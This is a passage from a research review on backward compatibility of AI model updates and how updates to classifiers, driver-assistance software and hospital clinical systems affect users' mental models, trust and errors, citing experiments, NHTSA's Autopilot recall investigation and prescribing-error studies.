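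Marvin was right 80% of the time at first, so a player who always accepted its answers would earn nothing on average (0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0). To make money, players had to learn which objects Marvin got wrong. Its errors followed a rule based on visible features; for example, it got blue squares wrong. A player who knew this rule could compute the answer for blue squares, accept Marvin's answer for everything else and earn an average of 3.2 cents per object.

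Players learned these rules more easily when the rules involved fewer features and had no exceptions. People seem to learn the error patterns of more realistic systems too. In *Measuring User's Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), users of a speech translator gradually got better at asking for a new translation only when they needed one.

At the 75th object, Bansal and colleagues raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%. In one group, its errors still followed the old rule. A second group got a compatible update, which narrowed the rule (for example, from all blue squares to small blue squares) so that Marvin made no new errors. A third group got an incompatible update, which made Marvin wrong about some objects it used to get right.

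Players with the compatible update did better than players whose Marvin never changed. Players with the incompatible update did worse than the players with an unchanged Marvin, even though their own Marvin was now more accurate. Their scores dropped after the update and levelled off again once they had learned the new rule.

The payoffs in the table show why the old rule became so costly. They are the average number of cents that different players would earn per object, assuming that all of Marvin's errors after the incompatible update are new.

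| Player | Before the update | After a compatible update | After an incompatible update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the old rule | 3.2 | 3.2 | 0.2 |
| Always accepts | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Knows the new rule | – | 3.4 | 3.4 |

In this extreme case, a player with perfect knowledge of the old Marvin would earn less than someone who knew nothing and accepted every answer. The compatible update is safe because the old rule still works. The only drawback is that the player computes a few answers she could have accepted. She can't learn this from her score, because computing earns the same whether or not Marvin is right.

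Under these payoffs, players also had little to gain from the update. A player who learned the new rule instantly would earn only 15 cents more over the last 75 objects than with the old Marvin, and would lose 16 cents by accepting a single wrong answer. An incompatible update could still be worth having where mistakes do less harm or the improvement is larger.

The drop in scores doesn't prove negative transfer in the strict sense, because no group of newcomers played only with the new Marvin. The new rule also used three features instead of two, which made it harder for anyone to learn.

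### Counting the errors that an update adds

Bansal and colleagues calculate update compatibility, the share of the old model's correct answers that the new one keeps, as follows:

C(h₁, h₂) = Σ A(x, h₁(x)) · A(x, h₂(x)) / Σ A(x, h₁(x))

Here h₁ is the old model and h₂ the new one. A is 1 if the model's recommendation for case x is right and 0 if it is wrong, and the sums run over all cases. Suppose the old Marvin gets 800 of 1,000 objects right and the new one gets 850. The new Marvin's accuracy is 85% wherever its 150 errors fall, but C is 100% if they are all on objects that the old one also got wrong, and 650/800, or 81%, if they are all on objects that the old one got right.

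This score counts every case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong, including cases where users never trusted the old model. A second definition counts only those where a particular user trusted the old model, which is closer to what matters to that user. But a developer with thousands of users can't find out what each of them trusts, so Bansal and colleagues used the first definition.

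They then tested whether ordinary retraining produces compatible updates. They trained an old model on 200 examples and a new one on 5,000, and repeated this 500 times for each of three prediction tasks: whether a convict would reoffend, whether a borrower would fail to repay and whether a patient would die in hospital. They did this with both logistic regression and a small neural network. Performance in the table is measured by the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random case with the outcome than to a random case without it. Guessing would score 0.5.

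| Task | Model | Old performance | New performance | Compatibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending | Logistic regression | 0.68 | 0.72 | 72% |
| Reoffending | Neural network | 0.59 | 0.73 | 53% |
| Credit risk | Logistic regression | 0.72 | 0.77 | 66% |
| Credit risk | Neural network | 0.70 | 0.80 | 63% |
| Hospital deaths | Logistic regression | 0.68 | 0.77 | 40% |
| Hospital deaths | Neural network | 0.71 | 0.84 | 76% |

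Every new model ranked cases better than the old one, but it got wrong between 24% and 60% of the cases the old one had got right. Routine retraining may introduce fewer of these errors, since developers seldom go from 200 training examples to 5,000 in one step.

Although the new model ranked patients better, the figure of 40% implies that it gave fewer correct yes-or-no answers than the old one, unless the old one was quite poor. If the old model was right on a share *a* of cases, a new model that keeps 40% of those correct answers can be right on at most 0.4*a* + (1 − *a*), which exceeds *a* only if *a* is below 62.5%. Ranking can improve while correct answers fall because the area under the curve doesn't depend on a threshold, whereas compatibility does. *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?* (2026) cites an alternative for clinical models by Ötleş, Denton and Wiens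 (2023), who based compatibility on how the two models rank patients.

### Training a model to keep its old successes

Developers train a classifier by minimising a loss, a number that grows as the model gives less probability to the correct answer. For a yes-or-no question, the usual loss is:

L = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

The correct answer y is 1 for yes and 0 for no, and p is the probability that the new model gives to yes. To take the old model into account, Bansal and colleagues added a term that they call dissonance:

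L_c = L + λ_c · D, where D = L if the old model got the case right and 0 if it did not

The developer chooses the weight λ_c. If λ_c is 2, an error on a case that the old model got right counts three times as much as an equally bad error on any other case.

As Bansal and colleagues raised this weight for logistic regression, compatibility at first improved with little loss of performance, but further improvements brought growing losses. The pattern was similar on all three datasets. A developer could therefore avoid some new errors, but not all of them, with almost no loss of performance. When the loss becomes too large, Microsoft's *Creating better AI partners* (2019) recommends explaining the changes to users.

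Bansal and colleagues also tried training the new model to match the old one's probabilities, either on all cases or only on those the old model got right. Both methods worked less well than penalising new errors, because the old model's probabilities were unreliable.

Imitation has worked better for image classification. In *Positive-Congruent Training*, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) use the term "negative flip" for a new model's error on a case that the old model got right. In the worst case for Marvin, 150 of 1,000 objects (15%) would be negative flips. Yan and colleagues reduced negative flips by training the new model to imitate a reference model, with extra weight on the images that the reference got right. When the reference was an ensemble, a group of networks whose outputs are combined, flips fell further without any loss of accuracy. The trade-off that Bansal and colleagues found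 is therefore not inevitable, though an ensemble takes more computing power than a single network.

Other researchers have set a limit on negative flips and trained the best model that stays within it. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes this approach and applies a similar limit to a model that learns to decline questions it can't answer, so that it doesn't start declining questions it used to answer correctly. According to *Hyperspherical Simplex Representations for Backward-Compatible Retrieval* (2026), most methods for the related problem of keeping image-search results comparable between versions need the old model during training.

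*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) cites evidence that updated language models can fail on individual cases they used to handle, even as their average performance improves. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) points out that an update can also reduce robustness. The new model may still classify an image correctly but misclassify a manipulated version that the old model got right.

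For users, the number of new errors matters less than which cases they affect. A 2% rate of negative flips could mean a few extra errors of every kind, or complete failure on one rare kind of case that everyone has stopped checking. This sort of training has also not yet been shown to help people. Bansal's players used a simulated assistant whose errors the researchers wrote by hand, not a model trained with the new loss.

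### A switch that nobody announced

*Silent Updates* (2026) defines a silent update as a change that materially affects how a deployed AI system behaves for its users and is not publicly disclosed. In *What Lies Beneath?*, Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2025) tested whether people can detect such a change. They asked 252 people recruited online to identify soldiers and others in portraits from the American Civil War. On each of eight trials, a facial-recognition model returned a ranked list of similar faces from an archive, and the participant looked for photos of the same person. The software randomly selected one of two Microsoft models, from 2017 and 2021. From the second trial on, participants also judged whether the model had changed since the previous trial.

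At the same confidence threshold, the old model returned 378 faces on average and the new one returned 20. In the researchers' tests, the old model found 54% of the correct matches and the new one found 76%. When participants compared two trials, the screen showed them how many results each search had returned and how long it had taken.

Participants were right about 49% of the time, no better than guessing. They reported a change on 57% of the trials where there was one and on 62% of the trials where there was none. They tended to answer "different", perhaps because they were asked about changes on every trial and most trials showed a new portrait. People who aren't expecting a change would probably report fewer, real or imagined.

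The number of results and the search time had no reliable effect on these judgements. Participants relied on how accurate each model had seemed to them. Mohanty and colleagues contradict themselves about the direction of this effect, writing in one place that a larger difference in perceived accuracy made people more likely to detect a switch and in another that it made them less likely to.

Participants rated the new model as more accurate than the old one, at 34 compared with 18 on a scale from −100 to 100. They also spent about 17 seconds less on each search. They adapted their behaviour to the model's output without knowing that the model had changed, and believing that it had changed made almost no difference to their behaviour.

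Mohanty and colleagues conclude that the better model barely improved people's performance. Of the correct matches that appeared in the search results, participants identified 63% with the new model and 56% with the old one, and false identifications were about equally common. But these percentages leave out the new model's main advantage, which was that its search results included more of the correct matches. Multiplying the averages suggests that participants and model together found roughly 48% of all matches with the new model and 30% with the old one, which would be a large gain from an update that participants couldn't detect.

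This doesn't contradict the result of the Marvin game. The participants had no time to learn either model's errors, so they had no outdated knowledge to mislead them.

Mohanty and colleagues found people with such knowledge on Civil War Photo Sleuth, a website that had long used the old model. In 2023 the site added the new model and a button for switching between the two. Ten regular users each investigated ten photos over two weeks and kept a diary. The researchers told them which model was new but not how it differed.

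Users found the new model more useful for 54 photos, the old one for 27 and both together for 19. One user saw that the old model had ranked second a match that the new one missed entirely. He could spot this negative flip only because he still had both versions.

The users' theories about the models conflicted. One thought the new model focused on hairstyle, another on the eyes and nose. Some thought it was faster, although the two models took equally long, and one suspected it could read the writing on the photos. Telling experienced users that a model is new evidently does not give them an accurate idea of what has changed.

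### New explanations for the same predictions

Some systems explain their predictions, and an update can change these explanations too. *Backward Compatibility in Tree-Based Explanations and Enhanced CART Algorithm* (2026) describes attempts to measure the compatibility of explanations separately from that of predictions. In Wang and Yin's experiments (*Watch Out for Updates*, 2023), participants judged 15 cases with an AI model's help, learned that the developers were updating the model, and judged 15 more. The updated models all made the same predictions on these cases but gave different reasons for them.

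Each explanation consisted of the two features that contributed most to the prediction. For one group, the new model's explanations contained the same features as the old model's would have. For a second group, one of the two features usually changed, and for a third, both usually did. One experiment, with 361 people, was about whether mushrooms were poisonous, a subject few people know much about. Two more, with 394 and 412 people, were about whether borrowers would repay loans. In one, the update replaced odd reasons, such as the month the bank issued the loan, with sensible ones, such as income, and in the other it replaced sensible reasons with odd ones.

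Changed explanations had no reliable effect on how often people followed the model's advice in any of the experiments. But among participants who had understood the old loan model, trust in the model rose by about half a standard deviation when the reasons it gave became sensible and fell by as much when they became odd. People who noticed a bigger change in the explanations also tended to think that the model's accuracy had improved more, which suggests that they expect an update to be an improvement.

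A new explanation can therefore reassure users about predictions that are no better than before. Users could also make the opposite mistake and lose trust in a model because it has learned a real but surprising pattern.

The lack of an effect on behaviour is weaker evidence than the number of participants suggests. Wang and Yin chose the first 15 cases so that they repeated three simple patterns. When asked what the model would predict for each pattern, fewer than 30% of participants got all three right, so most had no accurate mental model for the update to disturb.

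### Showing people where two versions differ

Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, tested whether examples could help people judge an update. Their 280 participants trained a software agent that moved around a grid, gaining points for blue and green balls and losing points for red balls, lava and every step. In each of five rounds, participants watched the agent on one board and corrected its moves. The software then replaced the agent with whichever available one best matched the corrections so far.

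Updates often made the agent worse. In the group that had to accept every update, the new agent did better on the board used for training 74% of the time, but its average score over 18 boards improved only 65% of the time. The other participants could reject an update after watching the old and new agents side by side. One group saw them on the training board, another on a random board, and a third on the board where their scores differed most. The researchers had warned all participants that an update could make the agent worse.

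When the new agent was worse on average, people who had seen the board with the biggest difference kept the old agent 72.7% of the time. People who had seen the training board did so 42.0% of the time, which is worse than chance. A new agent could look better on the training board and still be worse on most others, so these people were not necessarily careless. They were also more likely to say that the demonstration had helped them see the effect of their corrections, so their satisfaction was a poor guide to how well they had judged the update.

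Judging from the reported test, these percentages represent 56 of 77 choices and 29 of 69. The test treats choices by the same person as independent, so the difference, though large, is less certain than the reported p-value of 0.0002 indicates.

The method would also be harder to use outside a game. To find the most revealing board, Solomon and colleagues scored both agents with a known formula. A developer who can do that already knows which agent is better and doesn't need to ask the user. Developers of a classifier could more practically show users cases where the two versions disagree, with the correct answers where these are known. Most operators can't reject an update, so they would need these examples to learn where the new version fails. The experiment did not test whether users learned this.

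### Update opacity and its remedies

The philosopher Joshua Hatherley argues that users also need to know why an updated model behaves differently. In *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (Hatherley, 2025), he defines update opacity as experts' inability to tell, by inspecting a model, why it gives a different output from an earlier version for the same input. He imagines a doctor who enters identical details for two patients, one before an update and one after, and gets different diagnoses. The newer version isn't always right, so she can't tell whether the update corrected an error or introduced one. She could face the same problem if she worked at two hospitals that had each retrained the model on their own patients.

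Hatherley expects update opacity to make such conflicts harder to resolve and to keep users' mental models out of date for longer. His evidence that updates disrupt users comes from the Marvin game. His claim that opacity prolongs the disruption is a prediction, because nobody compared players who knew the reason for a change with players who did not.

He considers the objection that this is a double standard, because human experts and medical guidelines also change without explanation. He replies that people can answer questions about why they changed their minds, that small changes to a model can have drastic effects, and that a model influences far more decisions than one expert does. The first reply applies to experts but not to guidelines, although a doctor can at least compare the old and new versions to see what changed.

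Hatherley objects to every remedy he considers. He rejects ordinary explanation tools because they describe only the current version, but a developer who keeps the old version can run the tool on both. His objection to explanations designed to contrast two versions is stronger. He argues that they would only approximate the models' real reasoning and might make users overconfident. The loan experiments support this objection, since sensible-looking reasons raised people's trust in unchanged predictions.

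Another remedy is an update card, a short notice of changes in a model's performance, limitations and error boundary. Hatherley doubts that developers could write one every other day, a fair point about systems that change that often. He also objects that a card would not explain why the model's reasoning had changed, but users can often manage without that explanation. A player who reads that Marvin now errs on large red circles does not need to know why. Bansal and colleagues raise a harder problem. Retraining can shift the error boundary in many places at once, and there may be no summary of the changes that a person could understand.

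Hatherley's first objection to compatible updates is that they sacrifice accuracy. The experiments with the new loss function suggest that this sacrifice is small at first, and the work with ensembles suggests that developers can sometimes avoid it. His second objection is that compatibility is hard to measure where nobody can establish the right answer, as with sepsis, which has no agreed diagnostic test. This is a serious difficulty, but the lack of a right answer makes accuracy just as hard to measure. Even then, developers can count how often two versions disagree and have experts examine those cases.

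When the model Marvin was updated, it became more accurate but its users' results got worse, so testing a new model alone isn't enough. Developers could instead test it with people who know the old version.

Hatherley concludes that interpretable models, such as small decision trees, may often be the best choice for high-stakes decisions until something better comes along. Users could then read and compare the old and new rules. The argument is most convincing for models that use a few facts about a patient or a borrower. A model that works from thousands of pixels is much harder to reduce to readable rules. Understanding the new rules also would not prevent capture slips, as the students with swapped keys showed.

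### What lay participants and simple tasks leave open

Apart from the ten users of the photo website, the people in these experiments were new to the systems they used. Marvin's players had judged 75 objects before the update, whereas a professional may have worked with one version for years. Longer practice could strengthen old habits, but it could also help a professional notice when something is wrong. None of these experiments shows which effect is larger.

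Marvin's players also saw the result of each decision immediately. Without such feedback, people may not adjust at all. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that people who learned the correct answers adjusted how much they relied on a language model's advice to match its reliability, and that they needed this feedback to rely less on a failing model. Even then, they generally kept giving some weight to a consistently unhelpful model. Recovery is therefore likely to be slower at work than in the game.

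The game was also unusually easy to relearn, because Marvin's errors depended on two or three features that every player could see. A real classifier may make errors on images that look to its operator just like the ones it gets right. She could not learn its error boundary precisely, so an update would make less of her knowledge outdated. But she might still have learned roughly how often to trust the classifier, and if an update changed that, she would have no visible pattern to help her find out.

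## Drivers and remotely updated driver assistance

Many new cars have driver assistance that controls speed, steering or both while the driver supervises. Manufacturers can change this software remotely through an over-the-air update, and the car looks the same afterwards. Unlike the people who played the Marvin game, car owners often have months or years of practice with a system before the manufacturer changes it.

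### What a remote update can change

Adaptive cruise control holds a speed that the driver sets and slows the car to keep its distance from the one ahead. An update could shorten that distance without changing any buttons. At 70 mph, a two-second gap is about 63 metres and a one-and-a-half-second gap is about 47. A driver used to the longer gap might brake needlessly after such an update, or she might accept the shorter one and have less time to react.

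An update can also change what the car brakes for, how it steers and how closely it monitors the driver. In a dissertation on advanced driver assistance systems (ADAS), *Driver’s mental model assessment on ADAS after over-the-air updates*, Kim (2024) points out that drivers may have to revise their mental models whenever an update alters steering, acceleration or braking.

Other updates change only the signals that drivers see. Volvo Cars describes one that changed the icons of Pilot Assist, its driver-assistance system. Before the update, the icon was orange when Pilot Assist stopped because it couldn't detect the road lines. Afterwards, it was white with a red diagonal dash. Both versions also showed a written message, but a driver who had learned to watch for orange might not look for the message.

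A notice about an update may mean little to owners who don't know what their car has. In *Do I have it?*, Mohammad, Kim and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,487 US owners of recent models that come with both adaptive cruise control and lane keeping as standard. Of these, 17.1% wrongly believed that their car had no adaptive cruise control, and 29.4% that it had no lane keeping. The researchers checked the answers against a catalogue of models, not the cars. Owners who were correct and confident tended to say that they had used the system before, that the car gave clear feedback or that a dealer had explained it, but a remote update doesn't involve a dealer.

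### New functions in the Iowa simulator

At the University of Iowa, 96 drivers learned adaptive cruise control in a simulator and then received an update that added either pedestrian detection or a traffic-jam function. Kim compared drivers who had experienced the new function with drivers who had not. Experiencing pedestrian detection made drivers more confident that they understood it but did not improve their understanding. Experiencing the traffic-jam function improved drivers' understanding without necessarily making them more confident.

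The difference may come from how often each function acts. Pedestrian detection does nothing visible until someone steps into the road, so a driver who sees it work once learns little about when it will fail. A traffic-jam function works continuously, which gives the driver more chances to see what it does and where its limits are.

Both updates added to a system that otherwise worked as before, so they did not make drivers' earlier knowledge false. Kim's second study is closer to that problem because it examined what drivers carried over from a familiar system to a new one. Shared features were associated with better understanding of the new system, much as shared rules helped the typists who changed text editors. Drivers had more difficulty where the systems were inconsistent. Negative transfer would produce this pattern, although the study measured drivers' understanding and confidence,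 not crashes.

Toyota worked with the university on this research and has drawn practical advice from it. According to StatePoint's *Understanding Your Car's Evolving Technology* (2024), an article Toyota sponsored, drivers don't necessarily need education about updates to functions that require nothing from them, such as automatic emergency braking, but for other updates they may need a description of the function or of their own responsibilities.

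The advice about emergency braking is questionable. Pedestrian detection also requires nothing from the driver when it works, yet it was the function that raised drivers' confidence without improving their understanding. A driver who overestimates it could pay less attention to people near the road.

Gaspar, Carney and colleagues (2023), in *A Network Analysis Approach to Quantifying Changes in ADAS from Over-the-Air Updates*, offer a different way to decide which updates need explaining. They represent a system as a network of connected components, add the driver as another component and measure how the strength of the connections changes. Their example compares an adaptive cruise control system before and after an update. The method could flag a large redesign before any driver has used it. But a small design change can still reverse what a driver has to do, so the size of a change may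 not show how dangerous it is.

It is also unclear when drivers should receive the explanation. *Toyota Consumer Education* describes another part of the Iowa project, in which drivers visit the simulator several times and receive the education at different points.

### Six months with a new car

Owners can be slow to learn a system even when nobody has announced a change to it. In *An Examination of How Longer-Term Exposure and User Experiences Affect Drivers’ Mental Models*, Carney, Gaspar and colleagues (2022) followed 39 people who had just bought their first car with adaptive cruise control. The owners took the same test six times over six months. Most of the questions were true-or-false, so guessing would get about half of those right.

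| | First test | After six months |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 68.6% | 74.9% |
| What the system does | 89.5% | 87.8% |
| What it can't do | 57.5% | 65.9% |
| Confidence | 70.6% | 84.1% |

Only the rise in confidence was clearly larger than chance would explain. The owners understood the basic functions from the start and learned mostly about the system's limits, such as its trouble detecting motorcycles or stopped vehicles.

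At the end of the study, 12 of the 37 owners who completed it had weak knowledge and high confidence. They averaged 67% on the test, slightly less than when they began, while their confidence had risen by 18.5 points. Carney and colleagues formed this group from the final results, so it probably includes some people who had a bad last test. The test also covered a typical system, so an owner whose car worked differently could have lost marks for describing it correctly.

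Carney and colleagues cite a study by Beggiato and others (2015), in which 15 drivers made ten trips with adaptive cruise control. The drivers' knowledge of the system improved steeply at first and levelled off after about 115 miles, but they seemed less aware of limits they had not encountered. If an update changes how a car handles a rare situation, many owners will not have known how the car handled it before. The owners at risk from the change are those who have been in that situation and remember what the car did.

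Deliberate exposure to rare situations speeds up learning. In the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Change in Mental Models of ADAS in Relation to Quantity and Quality of Exposure* (2023), 16 beginners drove a simulator four times, about a week apart. Some met only routine difficulties, such as slow vehicles, while others also met rare ones, such as a car straddling two lanes. The second group understood the system as well after one session as the first group did after four. With so few drivers, the size of this advantage is uncertain, but the result suggests that manufacturers should show owners the situations in which an update has changed the system's behaviour.

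In *Effects of Training Content and Approach on Drivers’ Understanding*, Zhang, Kim and Brennan (2025) found that training improved drivers' knowledge, but they found little evidence that it improved their decisions.

### The Autopilot recall

The best-documented update to driver assistance in cars already on the road is Tesla's recall of Autopilot, which steers and controls speed while the driver supervises. Tesla filed the recall, covering about two million cars, in December 2023 after an investigation by NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator. Electrek's *Tesla Autopilot is again under NHTSA investigation after doubts over recall remedy* (2024) reports that Tesla issued the fix as an over-the-air update and disputed the regulator's findings.

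Part of the update concerned drivers' confusion between modes. If a driver turned the wheel hard enough, the car stopped steering itself but kept controlling its speed. A driver who did this by accident could believe that the car was still steering. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) counts 111 crashes in which this appeared to happen. Of the 55 that investigators examined in most detail, 43 happened less than five seconds after the driver overrode the steering.

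According to NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), Tesla's remedy added an option to start Autopilot with one pull of the control instead of two. With this option on, accidentally overriding the steering also switches off the cruise control, so the car slows noticeably. The option therefore changes both how drivers start Autopilot and what happens when they turn the wheel while it is on.

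Tesla left the option off in cars already on the road, so drivers had to find it in a menu. NHTSA's testers could switch it on and off while driving. Leaving it off avoided surprising drivers used to the old behaviour, but anyone who didn't turn it on kept the old hazard. Fortune (2024) quotes Koopman, an outside critic, who questioned the point of a remedy that drivers have to turn on themselves. The option also makes a new mistake possible, because someone who drives two Teslas with different settings could expect one to slow down when it won't.

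The update also changed how Autopilot monitored drivers. Monitoring became stricter just after drivers switched Autopilot on and, away from highways, as the car approached traffic lights or other traffic controls. Drivers who repeatedly ignored warnings could lose Autopilot for a week. On two models, the warning text became larger and moved higher on the screen.

By May 2024, NHTSA had counted 20 crashes in cars with the remedy installed. In nine, the car hit something in its path; in six, it lost grip; and in five, the driver accidentally overrode the automated steering. The count shows that the remedy did not eliminate the problem, but not whether crashes became rarer, because it doesn't account for miles driven. Tesla had meanwhile adjusted the sensitivity of the new monitoring and released separate updates to reduce skids on wet roads and collisions in turn lanes, which makes it even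 harder to attribute any change in crashes to one update.

### How drivers adapt to warnings

Drivers learn both to obey attention warnings and to satisfy them without paying attention. AutoVision News' *AAA Research Shows Drivers Become Comfortable With ADAS Over Time* describes an AAA study on real roads in which drivers received more attention warnings as they became familiar with their cars over six to eight weeks. In 103 interviews by Nordhoff and others (2023), Tesla users reported that the hands-on-wheel check was easy to get round or misunderstand. NHTSA found that drivers had crashed while meeting Autopilot's attention requirements, so passing the check did not mean that a driver was watching the road.

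*Behavioural adaptation in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (ADAS) use* (Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios, 2026) reports interviews with 60 Australian drivers and identifies adaptation to warnings as one of four main themes. One driver said people who get used to a parking alarm can have trouble in a car without one. Another said his wife struggled to reverse into a space when a garage lent her a car with no camera.

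Some of these habits continue after the assistance ends. Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios cite Miller and Boyle (2019), who measured drivers' behaviour and found that those who had used lane keeping still took long glances away from the road after they returned to steering for themselves, when looking away was more dangerous. A driver would notice the loss of assistance more easily than a revised warning.

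The effect of an outdated expectation should therefore depend on whether an update makes warnings earlier or later. Suppose a driver has learned that her car warns her after she looks away for five seconds. If an update shortens this to three, she will get an extra warning because she still expects five. If an update lengthens it to eight, she may keep looking at her phone for three seconds longer while she waits for the warning, and at 70 mph she would travel another 94 metres.

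This remains a prediction. The AAA drivers and the Australian interviewees adapted to the warnings they had, but neither study compared the same people before and after an update changed the warnings. The Autopilot recall did change the warnings, but NHTSA's tests measured the car's behaviour rather than the drivers'. Its testers found that, with the cabin camera covered, the remedy made no difference to when the warnings began, so some of what drivers had learned about their timing may have remained correct.

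### Owners' accounts of updates

Owners describe having to relearn their cars. Mukherjee, Kumar and Cabrera (2026), in *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles*, interviewed people who use Tesla's supervised self-driving software. One described having to rebuild trust from scratch after each update. That driver at least knew to be careful, which is what announcing a change should achieve.

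In other accounts, an update made it easier for drivers to trust the system. *A Meaningful Human Control Perspective on User Perception of Partially Automated Driving* (2024) reports that one Tesla driver had distrusted Autopilot because it often put the car in the wrong lane, but gained confidence after an update made the car ask for confirmation before changing lanes. Another driver had to get used to the car handling lane changes, then motorway ramps, then city traffic, as each upgrade extended what it could do.

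These accounts are owners' memories of how updates felt, and nobody recorded whether their driving changed. Also, an owner whose car became slightly worse at detecting motorcycles would have nothing to report unless she encountered a motorcycle.

### Crashes after an update

In its two 2024 documents, NHTSA doesn't attribute any crash to a driver who expected a car to behave as it had before an update. The regulator reviewed 956 crashes from January 2018 to August 2023 in which Autopilot had allegedly been in use. It sorted them mainly by what the car did, such as hitting an obstacle or losing grip, and had no category for outdated expectations. It attributed the collisions with obstacles mainly to drivers not paying attention. In 59 of the 109 cases with enough data, an attentive driver could have seen the hazard at least five seconds before the impact.

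A driver who looked away because an earlier version had always worked on that stretch of road would also count as inattentive. Investigators could identify such a case only if they knew which versions the driver had used and what he had learned from them. Surviving drivers may not know that the software had changed, and investigators can't ask drivers who died what they expected.

The timing of crashes could provide better evidence. If drivers received an update every eight weeks and crashed twice as often in the first week after it as in each of the other seven, that first week would contain 22% of crashes, compared with 12.5% if updates had no effect. In a sample of 20 crashes, the first week would contain four or five instead of two or three, a difference too small to detect. In a sample of 211, the number of collisions with obstacles in NHTSA's review, it would contain 47 instead of 26.

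In its letter, NHTSA asked Tesla for much of the data needed to check whether crashes rose after updates, including when each car installed the remedy, its recent software versions and the fleet's weekly mileage. Even a clear rise could come from faults in the new software. Outdated expectations would be the likelier cause if established owners crashed more often after an update but people who had only ever driven the new version did not.

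Simulator studies can't settle this, because an hour with the old version gives a person little time to form a habit. Carney and colleagues fitted six difficult situations into a drive of about 40 minutes, whereas an owner may go for months without meeting one. In their simulator, a driver who failed to stop passed through the obstacle. The UK Department for Transport's *Understanding Human Factors in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026), a review of 59 studies, calls for longer practice sessions, more research on real roads and studies that follow drivers over time.

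## Hospital studies of moves from one clinical software system to another

When a hospital changes its clinical software, trained staff have to do familiar work in an unfamiliar program from a known date. Hospitals also record prescriptions, test results and deaths, so researchers can compare the months after the switch with the months before it, a baseline that crash investigators rarely have.

A move from one clinical software system to another resembles a software update more closely than a move from paper to software does, although it changes far more than most updates do. Doctors who have only written on paper have work routines to unlearn, but no habits about which menu to open or which warning to dismiss. Many hospital studies follow a move from paper. In *Transitioning from One Electronic Health Record to Another*, Miake-Lye, Cogan and colleagues (2023) found only 40 publications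 on moves between systems up to July 2022, many of them about a single site. In 23 of the 40, the new system could do more than the old one, which makes the effect of the change itself harder to isolate.

### Doctors who changed prescribing software

In April 2008 a clinic affiliated with a New York medical school replaced its own record program with a commercial one. Doctors could prescribe electronically in both programs, but the new one gave them many more warnings, such as those about allergies and duplicate drugs. Erika Abramson and colleagues at Weill Cornell Medical College checked nearly 4,000 prescriptions written by fewer than 20 of the clinic's doctors. Healthcare IT News' *Docs find upgrading to a new EHR difficult despite Rx benefits* reports that errors fell from about 36 per 100 prescriptions before the switch to about 12 per 100 one year later.

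Most of this improvement came from a drop in abbreviation errors. Doctors had often used abbreviations that can lead to harm, such as "QD" for "once daily", and the new program warned them when they did. These errors fell from about 24 per 100 prescriptions to 6, though they remained the most common type. All other errors, including wrong doses and directions, rose from about 9 per 100 to 18 at twelve weeks, then returned to roughly their old level by the end of the year. The total was never higher than before the switch, so a clinic that tracked only the total would have missed this increase.

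Negative transfer could have caused the increase, but so could ordinary unfamiliarity with a complicated program, and the study included no newcomers for comparison.

Healthcare IT News describes a survey of doctors who had switched programs. Only a third thought the new program was safer, 60% said its alerts weren't useful, and two-thirds said it slowed down drug orders and refills. In *Physician experiences transitioning between an older versus newer electronic health record*, Abramson, Patel and colleagues (2012) interviewed 19 doctors, who found the move extremely difficult despite intensive help from the clinic's technical staff.

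Two years after the switch, 13 of the clinic's doctors gave further interviews for *How Physician Perspectives on E-Prescribing Evolve over Time* (Abramson, Patel and colleagues, 2017). They had needed nearly two years to feel as efficient at prescribing as before. Speed mattered a great deal to them, yet most still did not use the program's shortcuts, much like the typists who kept using slower methods after changing text editors.

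Health Exec's *Case study* reports that the error rate was low by then, at 3.8 per 100 in a check of 1,905 prescriptions. But the developers had also made fixes to the program in the meantime, and it now interrupted doctors with fewer alerts. The improvement therefore reflects both these changes and what the doctors had learned.

### Order-entry software and child deaths

The most serious claim about harm from new clinical software comes from the Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh. In October 2002 the hospital took six days to introduce order entry, in which doctors order drugs and tests by computer, throughout the building. Han, Carcillo and colleagues (2005), in *Unexpected Increased Mortality After Implementation*, studied 1,942 children transferred from other hospitals for specialised care. In the 13 months before the change, 39 of 1,394 died (2.80%). In the five months after it, 36 of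 548 died (6.57%); at the earlier rate, about 15 would have died. After adjustment for other differences between the two groups, the odds of death were 3.28 times as high after the change (95% confidence interval 1.94 to 5.55).

Two other children's hospitals had better results. *Computerized Provider Order Entry Implementation* (Del Beccaro, Jeffries and colleagues, 2006) compared death rates in a Seattle intensive care unit in the 13 months before and after order entry arrived. The rate fell from 4.22% to 3.46%, a difference that chance could explain, and the study found no increase in the first five months. The data included only 284 children transferred from elsewhere, the group most like the children in Pittsburgh.

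At Stanford's children's hospital, Christopher Longhurst and colleagues found that the death rate fell by 20% in the 18 months after order entry began in 2007. Lucile Packard Children's Hospital Stanford's *Stanford/Packard Study Shows For First Time Decrease In Mortality* (2010) reports this as two fewer deaths per 1,000 discharges, or 36 in total. Longhurst did not claim that the software had prevented all of these deaths. The hospital had also changed its intensive care staffing and introduced rapid response teams during the same period. *Impact of computerized physician order entry (CPOE) system* gives a confidence interval of 0.8% to 40% for the reduction, so the data are compatible with almost no improvement.

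The way each hospital introduced the software probably explains much of the disagreement. Pittsburgh changed several procedures at the same time. *Perceived Increase in Mortality After Process and Policy Changes* (Schneider, Spooner and colleagues, 2006) points out that doctors could no longer send orders until a child had arrived and staff had registered them, and that the hospital had moved drug dispensing to a central pharmacy. A commentary by Sittig and others, summarised in *Impact of computerized physician order entry (CPOE) system*, adds that a single order took one to two minutes to enter. At that speed, ten orders for a critically ill child would take 10 to 20 minutes.

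Joseph Carcillo, one of Han's co-authors, also blamed delay. In *Study: Implementation of CPOE can raise mortality* (2006), he explains that nurses could previously get drugs straight away from a machine near the bedside, but now had to wait for an order to pass through the computer. While the pharmacist was working on one order, the doctor couldn't add another.

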